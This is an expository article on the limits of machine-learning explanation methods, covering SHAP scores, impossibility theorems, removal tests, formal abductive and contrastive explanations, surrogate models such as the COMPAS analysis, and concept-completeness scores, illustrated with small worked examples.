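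The average output over all four combinations is 3/4. Fixing feature 1 before feature 2 raises the average to 1, a contribution of +1/4. If feature 2 is fixed first, the average rises to 5/4, and fixing feature 1 then lowers it to 1, a contribution of −1/4. Feature 1's two contributions average to 0, which is its score. Feature 2 contributes +1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it scores 1/4. The scores correctly add up to 1 − 3/4, but someone who took zero to mean "not used" would drop the only feature that can change this output on its own.

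Létoffé and colleagues call both scores misleading. They count a feature as relevant to a prediction only if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, and feature 2 does not. Their complaint is weaker for feature 2 than for feature 1. Learning that feature 2 is 1 raises the average output, and the tree uses feature 2 whenever feature 1 is 0, so the score of 1/4 is correct as a statement about averages. The zero for feature 1 is also arithmetically correct, but it hides the fact that the model uses feature 1.

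This also happens outside trees with a few discrete values. Létoffé and colleagues built a model with continuous inputs and outputs, whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, and found the same pattern. They also cite work that extends the result to models with smooth curves. These are all constructed examples, so they prove that a deciding feature can score zero but not that it often does.

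### Why the sum property cannot certify completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues describe the sum property as a check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". The property is useful when the number itself matters, as with an insurance premium, because it guarantees that the scores account for the whole difference. However, the scores for the lamp, the additive model and Létoffé's tree all pass this check.

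A method doesn't have to be sensible to pass this test. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues point out in *Soft Local Completeness* that a poor map of pixel scores will satisfy the property if you multiply every score by the required total and divide by the current one. This works for any map whose scores don't add up to zero, including a flat map that gives every pixel the same score. For Ana, a flat explanation would give each of her three details 0.21. The total would be right, but her repayment would count in her favour, even though it lowered the average in half of the orders and never raised it.

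Haddad and colleagues also argue that good explanations don't need the property, since several methods that lack it do well in faithfulness tests. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) goes further and drops the property as too restrictive.

Haddad and colleagues instead cover parts of an image with black, run the model, and compare its response with the sum of the scores for the pixels still visible. They call the difference the "completeness gap" and adjust the map to make it small across many random masks. In their illustration, a model's response to a picture of a great grey owl stays at 0.8 when they cover any of three outer regions. Only a central stripe containing the owl is visible in every version, so the stripe has to receive the whole 0.8.

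This stricter test separates the two models that SHAP could not. With (0, 0) as the baseline, switching on either input alone in the additive model changes the output by −1/2, and switching on both changes it by −1, so a score of −1/2 for each input fits every combination. In the lamp model, switching on either input alone changes the output by +1, but switching on both changes it by 0, so no pair of scores fits all three changes. The remaining gap between the scores and the output changes measures how far the model is from a sum of separate effects. Readers need to see this gap as well as the map, because the map alone looks equally complete for both models.

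### An impossibility theorem for importance scores

Scores can be unreliable even for simple questions, such as whether a higher income would have helped. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that, for many kinds of model, scores with the sum property can be no better than guessing for such questions.

One way to judge importance scores is to treat their reader as someone testing a hypothesis about how the output responds when one feature moves slightly from its current value. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The reader uses the scores to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis, and the decision may be partly random. Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis across all models that fit it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability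 of correctly rejecting the null hypothesis across all models that fit the alternative.

The theorem covers every scoring method that has the sum property and is linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. There are two assumptions:

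- The feature takes a continuous range of values, and some of the baseline lies outside the small range that the reader is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line segments outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can.

Under these assumptions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A reader who ignores the scores and tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

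The proof is easiest to follow for a model with one feature, such as income. Suppose the model gives an applicant who earns 3,000 an approval probability of 0.6, and its average output over the baseline is 0.5. The sum property then requires income's score to be 0.1. Whether the model's output is rising or falling near 3,000, its outputs at other incomes can be adjusted to keep the baseline average at 0.5 and the score at 0.1. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features. Changing the outputs far from the applicant further can give the feature any score without changing the model's behaviour near the applicant. The sum property is part of the problem because it ties the score to outputs far from the case the reader is asking about.

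Worst-case results can depend on strange models that nobody would train, so Bilodeau and colleagues studied simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. In the case they chose, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

They also ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess positions, proteins in bacteria, and the age of abalone, and three were standard collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and examined 20 test cases. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by moving the feature up and down by a tenth of its range.

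SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance. The image result may be less relevant to how people use saliency maps, because the test was about single pixels and people usually look at whole regions.

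### What the reader already knows about the model

The theorem does not apply when the reader knows that the model is simple. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP score of a feature as its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. A reader who knows both the value and the average can divide the score by that difference to recover the weight. The theorem also does not apply to the plain gradient for very small changes to the input, because the gradient by definition describes how the output responds to them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail for such changes because they also depend on a distant baseline.

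Günther and colleagues make the role of background knowledge precise. They start with all the functions that the model might be, given what the reader already knows, and ask which ones remain once the reader sees an explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions are less able, as a group, to fit random labels than the full set was. SHAP is informative about decision trees with a known maximum depth, but not about trees of unlimited depth, because these can fit any number of other cases with tiny branches that have no effect on the scores at the point being explained.

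Scores that are "not informative" in this technical sense can still contain some information. Ana's scores, for example, reveal that the lender approves 37.5% of the baseline applicants. Given this result, someone judging an explanation could ask a developer who publishes importance scores to also state a limit on the model's complexity. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients also become informative if the reader knows a limit on their size and the developer states how much the explanation can vary within a given distance of the case.

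As a more direct remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running it on enough altered inputs to find out. To check whether a model is sensitive to a watermark, for example, one can vary the watermark's pixels at random and see whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. With ten pixels and a limit on how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect a sensitivity of that size more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, so this works for narrow questions but not for a whole image.

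The invented lender's model needs far fewer runs. It refused Ben, whose repayments would be 1,100 a month. A clerk who reran his application, reducing the monthly repayment by 10 each time, would get an approval on the fourth attempt, at 1,060. But this requires access to the model, which applicants usually don't have.

### Scores as rankings and screening tools

Defenders of importance scores can accept these limits and make a weaker claim for the scores. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* says that people often consider SHAP the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions, and recommends it for patients with a mixture of risk factors. Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on its effectiveness in practice and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour.

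Ben's case supports the modest claim. Against the same baseline as Ana's, his SHAP scores are −0.5 for repayment, −0.125 for income and +0.25 for missed payments. The scores correctly rank the size of the repayment first among the things that counted against him. Unlike the scores from shuffling, their signs also distinguish the lender from one that reverses every decision. But Ben still can't work out how large a loan he could get. He and Ana both have an income of 3,200, which counts against him but in her favour, so neither of them can treat the income score as a fact about that income.

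Importance scores are better at showing that a model uses a feature than at showing that it doesn't. The interventional version of SHAP always gives zero to a feature the model ignores, so a nonzero score, if computed exactly, proves that the model uses the feature. A nonzero score from the conditional version doesn't prove this. Bilodeau and colleagues note earlier findings that the conditional version can give a large score to a completely irrelevant feature that is correlated with others.

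A score of zero for one case doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, as the decision tree showed. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The theorem rules out that inference unless one knows more about the model. Looking at many cases reduces the risk of overlooking a feature the model uses. In Létoffé's tree, feature 1 scores 0 at (1, 1) but 1/2 at (1, 0) and −1/2 at (0, 0), so an analyst who averaged the size of the scores over all the inputs would see that the tree uses it.

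*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry much the same information, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and (in the proof's own sense) complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that different models can fit the same data about equally well. If income and rent rise and fall together, one good model may rely on income and another on rent. A bank that retrains its model could then give customers different reasons although its predictions have hardly changed.

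### Corrected SHAP scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) both trace the misleading results to the choice of v. They try to repair the scores by keeping Shapley's rule but replacing the average output with a yes-or-no test. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues recommend, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output, and 0 otherwise.

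For the decision tree at (1, 1), fixing feature 1 guarantees the output and fixing feature 2 does not. Feature 1 therefore scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0, as Létoffé and colleagues wanted. In general, their corrected scores are zero for exactly those features that belong to no minimal set that guarantees the output.

The corrected scores better show which features matter to a prediction, but they show even less about what the model does with those features. They are never negative, so the reader can't tell the direction of each effect. Relabeling the outputs doesn't change them, so the lender and its exact opposite again have identical scores. They also don't distinguish the lamp from the additive model. At (1, 1), both inputs have to stay fixed to guarantee the output of either model, so every score is 1/2.

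All-or-nothing guarantees can also hide differences between features. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, give an example with three features in which fixing any two guarantees the output, so the corrected scores are all equal. But of the seven ways to change the output by altering two features, one involves features 1 and 2, four involve features 1 and 3, and two involve features 2 and 3. Huang and colleagues propose scores that reflect how many of these changes are blocked by fixing each feature, which ranks feature 3 first, then feature 1, then feature 2.

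Létoffé and colleagues used a tool called nuSHAP to test their corrected scores on 11 datasets. They compared its feature rankings with SHAP's, using a measure that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match) and gives most weight to the top few features. The average was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 for adult incomes and 0.00 for handwritten digits. They conclude there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, which is too strong for the iris data but fair for most of the other datasets.

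Low agreement between the two tools' rankings shows that the choice of v matters a great deal in practice. It doesn't show which ranking is better for a given purpose, because the tools measure different things. Checking a guarantee over every possible input is impractical for complex models, so nuSHAP checks it on a sample, and its guarantee covers only the sampled cases.

### How people misread scores

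Readers often draw conclusions that no version of these scores could support. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, 109 of them from leading journals. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs around one case. In 42% of the 150 papers, the researchers treated the scores as facts about the world rather than about the model.

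The mistaken claims took three main forms. Some papers treated a positive score as proof that a factor had a positive effect, some concluded that one factor mattered more than another, and some named the most influential factors. One paper used SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer. Another described what drives guest satisfaction and advised hotel managers to plan their services accordingly.

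Ragodos and colleagues tested whether SHAP and LIME scores match the true effects of features, using simulated data in which they knew those effects. Even with a linear relationship, independent features and an accurate model, the scores typically failed to match the true effects or their signs, and they did worse as the number of features grew.

SHAP scores can misrepresent a feature's effect partly because, in a linear model, each score multiplies that effect by the distance of the feature's value from its average. Suppose a higher income always helps an applicant and the average income is 3,000. An applicant who earns 2,800 will get a negative score for income, and a researcher who reads the sign as the effect of income will conclude that earning more does harm. Dividing each score by the feature's distance from its average brought the results closer to the true effects, but they still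 differed. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers may use the scores to propose hypotheses about the world, but need a separate analysis to test them.

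## Testing whether the named input features are enough

Anyone who can run a model can check a list of important features without trusting the method that produced it. They can delete the listed features, or delete everything else, and see how the output changes. For some models, they can also prove that the values of the listed features determine the output, whatever values the other features take.

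### Removal tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two removal scores for models that classify text. An explanation here is a set of words r from the text x. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted answer when it reads the whole text, m(x∖r) the probability it gives the same answer without those words, and m(r) the probability when it reads only those words. Then

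comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model's confidence falls when the named words are deleted, and low sufficiency, meaning that its confidence falls little when only those words are kept. A negative score means that the model's confidence rose after the deletion.

Suppose a model is 90% confident that "A slow start, but a superb and moving film" is a positive review.

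| Words named | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "superb", "moving" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "start" | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

"Superb" does well on sufficiency, but its low comprehensiveness shows that other words can take its place. Someone who ran only the sufficiency test would accept a list that leaves out "moving".

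Importance scores rank words but don't specify how many to include, so DeYoung and colleagues tested the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of each ranking and averaged the results. They also scored random rankings, because the results depend on the model as well as the explanation. On film reviews, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.06 and a sufficiency of 0.33, while LIME's rankings had 0.19 and 0.09. Attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a network's summary of the text, matched the passages that people had marked as evidence better than LIME's scores did. But their comprehensiveness was only 0.13, so a ranking that looks right to people may still be a worse account of what the model uses.

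Text length also affects the scores. On pairs of short sentences, LIME had its best comprehensiveness (0.44) but a poor sufficiency of 0.39. Those texts averaged 16 tokens, so the top 1% or 5% was at most one word, and few models could classify a sentence from that.

### How models react to missing features

Both scores can be misleading, because a model trained on whole pictures may react to the black patches that replace deleted pixels, not only to the loss of the information in those pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacked-out pixels pushed image classifiers towards unrelated classes and made LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones. One way to reduce this distortion, called missingness bias, is to use transformers, a type of network that can skip part of a picture instead of processing black pixels.

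*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example. A network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but masking irrelevant parts of the picture changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A removal test would wrongly count those parts as evidence for the tumour.

To measure the bias, they delete features at random from many inputs and count how often the model predicts each class. If p(c) is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share after deletion, then

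missingness bias = Σ q(c) × log( q(c) / p(c) )

where the sum runs over the classes. For instance, if a model calls half of the intact scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The bias is zero if the shares stay the same. That doesn't guarantee that each prediction stayed the same, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

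Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adds one linear layer that adjusts its output scores. They train this layer on pairs of intact and masked inputs, so that the corrected output for the masked input matches the model's prediction for the intact one. With four classes, as in the brain scans, the layer has only 20 adjustable numbers.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. It often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on masked inputs did. Retraining left a bias of only 0.0007 on the brain scans, but 0.17 on one set of exam questions. MCal's advantage seems to come from using a separate layer for each proportion of missing features, since a single layer for all proportions usually did worse than retraining.

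After the correction, LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain scans had better sufficiency scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the added layer is trained to preserve the original prediction when features are missing, which is also what the sufficiency score measures. The layer could hide a real loss of information along with the false reaction to the masks. Comprehensiveness also fell, which Sridhar and colleagues count as a sign of a more robust model, but which would make the explanations worse by DeYoung and colleagues' standard.

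An older remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, train a new model on what remains, and measure how much accuracy drops. The new model has been trained on data with these gaps, but it is a different model from the one being explained. If it can use rent in place of income, for example, income will look unimportant even if the original model depended on it. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and outsiders usually can't do it.

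A developer can also exploit the difference between test inputs and ordinary ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to improve both removal scores without changing the explanations or the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. The altered model is more confident when it receives only the named words and less confident when they are missing. A developer's good removal scores therefore mean little unless someone has checked how the model handles incomplete inputs.

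### Features that guarantee or change an output

Logical tests avoid the problem of choosing a replacement value by covering every value a feature is allowed to take. A set of features S is sufficient for a model's output on input x if fixing those features at their values in x guarantees that output, whatever allowed values the other features take. In symbols, f(z) = f(x) for every allowed input z that matches x on S. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed.

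A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can be changed to alter the output while all the others stay fixed, with no smaller subset that would work. The invented lender refused Ben, who earns 3,200, would repay 1,100 and has missed no payments. Suppose incomes can range from 2,000 to 4,000 and repayments from 500 to 1,100. Ben's income and repayment together guarantee a refusal, but neither does alone, so they form his only abductive explanation. He has two contrastive explanations, his income and his repayment, because changing either one could get him approved.

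Researchers call a sufficient set of features "smallest" if it has no unnecessary features or if no other sufficient set has fewer. An abductive explanation is smallest in the first sense, because removing any feature would make it insufficient, but a different sufficient set may have fewer features. Finding a set with the fewest features is usually much harder.

One can compute each kind of explanation from the other. If Ben had also missed two payments, the lender would have two separate grounds for refusing him, so the abductive explanations would be {missed payments} and {income, repayment}. To be approved, he would have to clear his missed payments and also change either his income or his repayment. The contrastive explanations would therefore be {missed payments, income} and {missed payments, repayment}.

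Every sufficient set must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, all the features in some contrastive explanation would be free to vary, and the output could change. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that meet this condition, called minimal hitting sets. Missed payments appear in both of Ben's contrastive explanations, so they form a hitting set on their own. A hitting set without them needs income from the first explanation and repayment from the second. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones.

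*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this connection for machine-learning models. It also showed that finding an abductive explanation takes more calls to a logical solver than finding a contrastive one. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), collecting contrastive examples and computing a hitting set is often faster than searching directly for the smallest sufficient set.

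### The cost of a guarantee

It is easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient to determine a decision tree's output. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) describes a method that fixes the values of those features, discards the branches they rule out, and checks whether all the remaining leaves give the same output. An abductive explanation can be found by starting with all the features and dropping them one at a time, keeping only those whose removal would allow the output to change.

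The table shows how the difficulty grows for other tasks and for neural networks, using results collected in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026). "Polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No polynomial method is known for any NP-hard problem, and Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are believed to be harder still.

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
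|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Find the sufficient set with the fewest features | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Find the contrastive set with the fewest features | Polynomial | NP-hard |

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that an abductive explanation can be found in polynomial time for any fixed number of trees. But the exponent can grow with the number of trees, and many practical models combine a large number of them.

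For neural networks, researchers use verifiers, programs that try to prove that an output stays the same throughout a range of inputs. They usually remove one feature at a time and use the verifier to check whether the guarantee still holds. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, note that the result can depend strongly on the order of removal. Choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

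*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees pixels in groups, without fixing an order. It calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival class, and frees a group only if the combined limit is too small for those pixels to change the prediction. On four small networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs, this took between 5 and 9 seconds per picture, compared with between 14 and 185 seconds for VeriX+, the leading earlier method. The simplest of these networks had two hidden layers of ten units each, but its explanations still contained about 225 of a digit's 784 pixels.

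FAME and exact methods were also tested on a network with seven main layers that classifies small colour photographs. The exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME finished, but took about 32 minutes per picture on a data-centre chip. It freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, and its guarantee covered only changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. The network might still change its answer if a freed pixel changed by more than that, so these explanations don't show that it ignores the freed pixels.

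Interactions between features account for much of the computation needed to find the smallest sufficient set. Refaeli and colleagues discuss neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each take one feature as input. For these models, the number of verifier calls needed to find the set grows only in proportion to the number of features. If each small network can take even a limited number of features together, finding the set becomes as hard as it is for neural networks in general.

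They propose a stricter test that is easier to compute, in which each small network can use a different value for the same free feature. In one of their examples, the outputs of two small networks add up to 1 whichever value their shared feature takes. If each network instead uses the value that lowers its own output, the total is −4, so the stricter test rejects a sufficient set. Any set that passes is sufficient, but it may contain more features than necessary.

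Another way to relax the test is to accept a set that preserves the output with high probability instead of certainty. This avoids very large explanations, but Bassan and colleagues point out that it makes finding a minimal set NP-hard even for one decision tree. The problem is hard because fixing an extra feature can lower the probability. For example, the lender approves Ana, who has missed no payments, and it approves three of the four original applicants who have missed none. If we also fix the repayment at her 1,000, two of those four applicants remain and the lender approves one, so the probability falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

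### When one sufficient set hides another

Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and that both are 1 in the input being explained. Fixing either feature at 1 guarantees this output, so {x₁} and {x₂} are both abductive explanations. An explainer that returns only {x₁} gives a correct and minimal explanation, but it doesn't show that the model also uses x₂.

Removing one feature at a time fails in the opposite way. If x₁ changes to 0, x₂ keeps the output at 1, and vice versa, so both features look irrelevant. Boumazouza and colleagues describe such features as "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical", so they don't free pixels together just because each one passed a separate check. Internal parts of a neural network can also compensate for each other when only one is removed.

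Together, the two removal scores detect the problem. An explanation that names only x₁ has a sufficiency of 0, the best possible here, because the output stays at 1 when x₂ is set to 0. But its comprehensiveness is also 0, because deleting x₁ doesn't change the output. Naming both features raises comprehensiveness to 1.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) proposes listing every minimal sufficient condition and reporting what fraction of the cases with the same output the list covers. Of the four possible inputs in this example, three give an output of 1. The condition "x₁ is 1" covers two of them, so its coverage is 2/3. Adding the condition "x₂ is 1" to the list raises the coverage to 1. A reader given only the first condition could tell from the 2/3 that the list was incomplete. Anchors, a popular tool that finds one sufficient condition,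 doesn't report this figure.

A full list of contrastive explanations also reveals every relevant feature. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that, in general, a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. In the "or" example, the only contrastive explanation is {x₁, x₂}. For decision trees with yes-or-no features, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute the whole list in polynomial time. The list also identifies the deciding feature in the tree where SHAP scored that feature zero.

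However, a full list for one input may leave out variables the model uses. The lender refused Ana's brother because of his missed payments, which are his only explanation of either kind, but the lender's rule also uses income and repayment. Covering the whole model requires a set of features that is sufficient for every possible input. Features outside such a set never affect the output, as the first half of the two-part criterion requires. Bassan and colleagues warn that these sets often include nearly all the features.

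Even a full list of the features a model uses may not show how the model uses them. The next table compares the "or" model, a model that outputs 1 only if both features are 1, and the corridor lamp, which is on when exactly one switch is up. In each case, both features start at 1.

| Model | Output | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Output after changing one feature | Output after changing both |
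|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" | 1 | {x₁} and {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} | 1 | 0 |
| "And" | 1 | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} and {x₂} | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} and {x₂} | 1 | 0 |

The "and" model and the lamp have identical explanations of both kinds, but changing both features reverses the output of the "and" model and does not change the lamp. Ben's explanations also leave him uncertain about how the lender uses the features. They correctly name income and repayment, but they would be the same if the lender required his income to exceed the repayment by more than 2,200.

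## Checking simplified models and lists of concepts

A list of input features leaves out the steps a model takes to use them. An explanation can supply steps by offering a simpler model that readers can follow, or by describing a network's workings with familiar concepts, such as "striped" or "has wings". But the simpler model may use different steps from the original, and a concept's value may contain information not covered by its name.

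### How a surrogate model can use the wrong variables

To fit a surrogate model, an analyst runs the original model on a set of inputs, records the outputs, and trains a simpler model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, to predict those outputs rather than the correct answers. A good surrogate therefore also copies the original's mistakes. The analyst then reports how often the two models agree.

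Rudin points out that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one case in ten, and readers can't tell which cases those are. Even when the two agree, the surrogate may be using different variables from the model. Suppose 100 people apply to the invented lender, 50 from a rich district and 50 from a poor one, and the lender approves 45 of the first group and 5 of the second. A surrogate that approves everyone from the rich district and nobody from the poor one agrees with the lender in 90 cases, but it uses only postcode, which isn't in the lender's rule.

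More applications of the same kind wouldn't expose the error, because income and postcode vary together in them. A better test is to change only the postcode on an application and run the lender's model again, and doing so never changes the decision.

### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race as a variable to scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the proprietary tool that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. According to Rudin, ProPublica then accused COMPAS of depending on race even after controlling for age and criminal history.

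Rudin objects that the surrogate's variables need not be the ones COMPAS uses, and suggests this may be the main flaw criminologists found in the analysis. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, COMPAS may not use race at all.

A linear model can reproduce another model's scores using a variable that the original ignores. Suppose a risk score depends only on age, and is 8 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. Everyone in group A is 20 or 40, and everyone in group B is 30. An analyst could reproduce every score with the formula "14 minus 0.3 for each year of age, minus 1 for members of group B". The formula needs the penalty for group membership only because the real score doesn't fall in a straight line with age.

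ProPublica told readers in its 2016 article that race was not among the 137 questions behind the COMPAS scores. Its central complaint was about errors. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. This comparison needs no surrogate, and it would be just as troubling if COMPAS ignored race. The linear model addressed a separate question, whether Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with similar ages and records. It provides some evidence that they did, though the wrong curve for age could distort the result, but it provides no evidence about which variables COMPAS uses.

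### CORELS and models that are their own explanation

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS, the list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences, comes from an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). A reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. The list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences and for a 22-year-old woman with two. For a 40-year-old, it predicts an arrest after four prior offences but not after three. The reader can also see that the rules do not use race.

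CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The analyst chooses λ. When λ is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm uses theorems to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

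The list is about as accurate as COMPAS on those data, and it is easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin also notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. A judge who could read the model would see that this variable was missing.

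However, CORELS learned from arrest records, not from COMPAS scores, so its list is a replacement for COMPAS, not an explanation of it. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the two work alike. Rudin and Carlson give another small model for the same task, a decision tree that uses juvenile criminal history but not sex. Both models are easy to read, but they use different variables.

### Simplified networks on new data

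Researchers who look inside a network often simplify its internal values rather than fit a separate model to its outputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether the simplified versions still match the original network on unfamiliar inputs.

They first trained small transformers to predict which bracket should close next in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified an attention head, the part of a transformer that controls how much information each token receives from earlier ones. The head does this by comparing lists of numbers, and the researchers kept only the few directions in which those lists varied most across 1,000 training strings.

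The simplified network with only four directions made the same predictions as the original almost every time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained nearly perfect but the simplified version often made different predictions, so someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the network. A different simplification, which let the head attend to only one token, would have led them to overestimate it. That version matched the original until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, and then did slightly better than the original.

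The researchers repeated the test with larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java programs. Simplified heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the program. When the network had to repeat such a word, agreement after simplifying this head was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java caused no clear drop, so new data don't always expose a difference.

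Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplifications kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that matter mainly in unfamiliar cases. Fitting a simplification to more varied data might help, but it could still miss details that the network represents only weakly. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified one part at a time. Simplifying several parts together might cause larger differences. Any report of how closely a simplified model agrees with the original needs to describe the inputs tested, including how far they differ from the inputs used for fitting.

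### The concept completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure whether a list of concepts contains enough information to account for a network's accuracy. They choose a layer inside the network and represent each concept as a direction in the space of that layer's values. An input's score for a concept is high when its values point in that direction. The test has three steps:

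1. Compute the concept scores for each input and discard everything else in the layer.
2. Train a small additional network to reconstruct the layer's values from the concept scores.
3. Feed the reconstruction into the rest of the original network and measure its accuracy.

The concept completeness score is then

η = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_model − A_guess)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy that any such reconstruction allows, A_model is the original network's accuracy, and A_guess is the accuracy of random guessing. If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the reconstruction is right 80% of the time, the score is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.75.

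The score doesn't measure what share of the model's concepts the list includes. Yeh and colleagues show this with "exclusive or", the function that controls the corridor lamp. With more than two inputs, it returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Suppose a model applies this function to ten concepts, each present in half of the model's inputs independently of the others. Someone who knows whether nine of them are present can still only guess the output, because the presence of the tenth reverses it. The list of nine therefore scores 0, and adding the tenth raises the score to 1.

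For the same reason, the score applies to the whole list, not to its individual concepts. Yeh and colleagues divide it among the concepts with Shapley's rule, which SHAP also uses. For the lamp, a list with only one switch scores 0 and a list with both scores 1, so each switch receives half.

They also developed a method that searches for concepts with a high score, and tested it on artificial pictures containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the correct labels. Participants looked at examples of each concept the method found and named the shape the examples had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes, while participants using the other methods identified between 2.75 and 3.9 on average. Each method had only eight participants, but the right answer was known, which is rare in this field.

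In a network that classifies photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the method found 53 distinct concepts. One was a grassy texture that counted towards "squirrel", "rabbit" and "bobcat", which suggests that the network uses the background as well as the animal. In another network, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts were enough for a score of 0.97. Two covered negative phrases and two covered mostly positive ones. Adding phrases typical of the most negative concept to the end of reviews lowered the network's average output from 0.516 to 0.103, so the network responds to such phrases.

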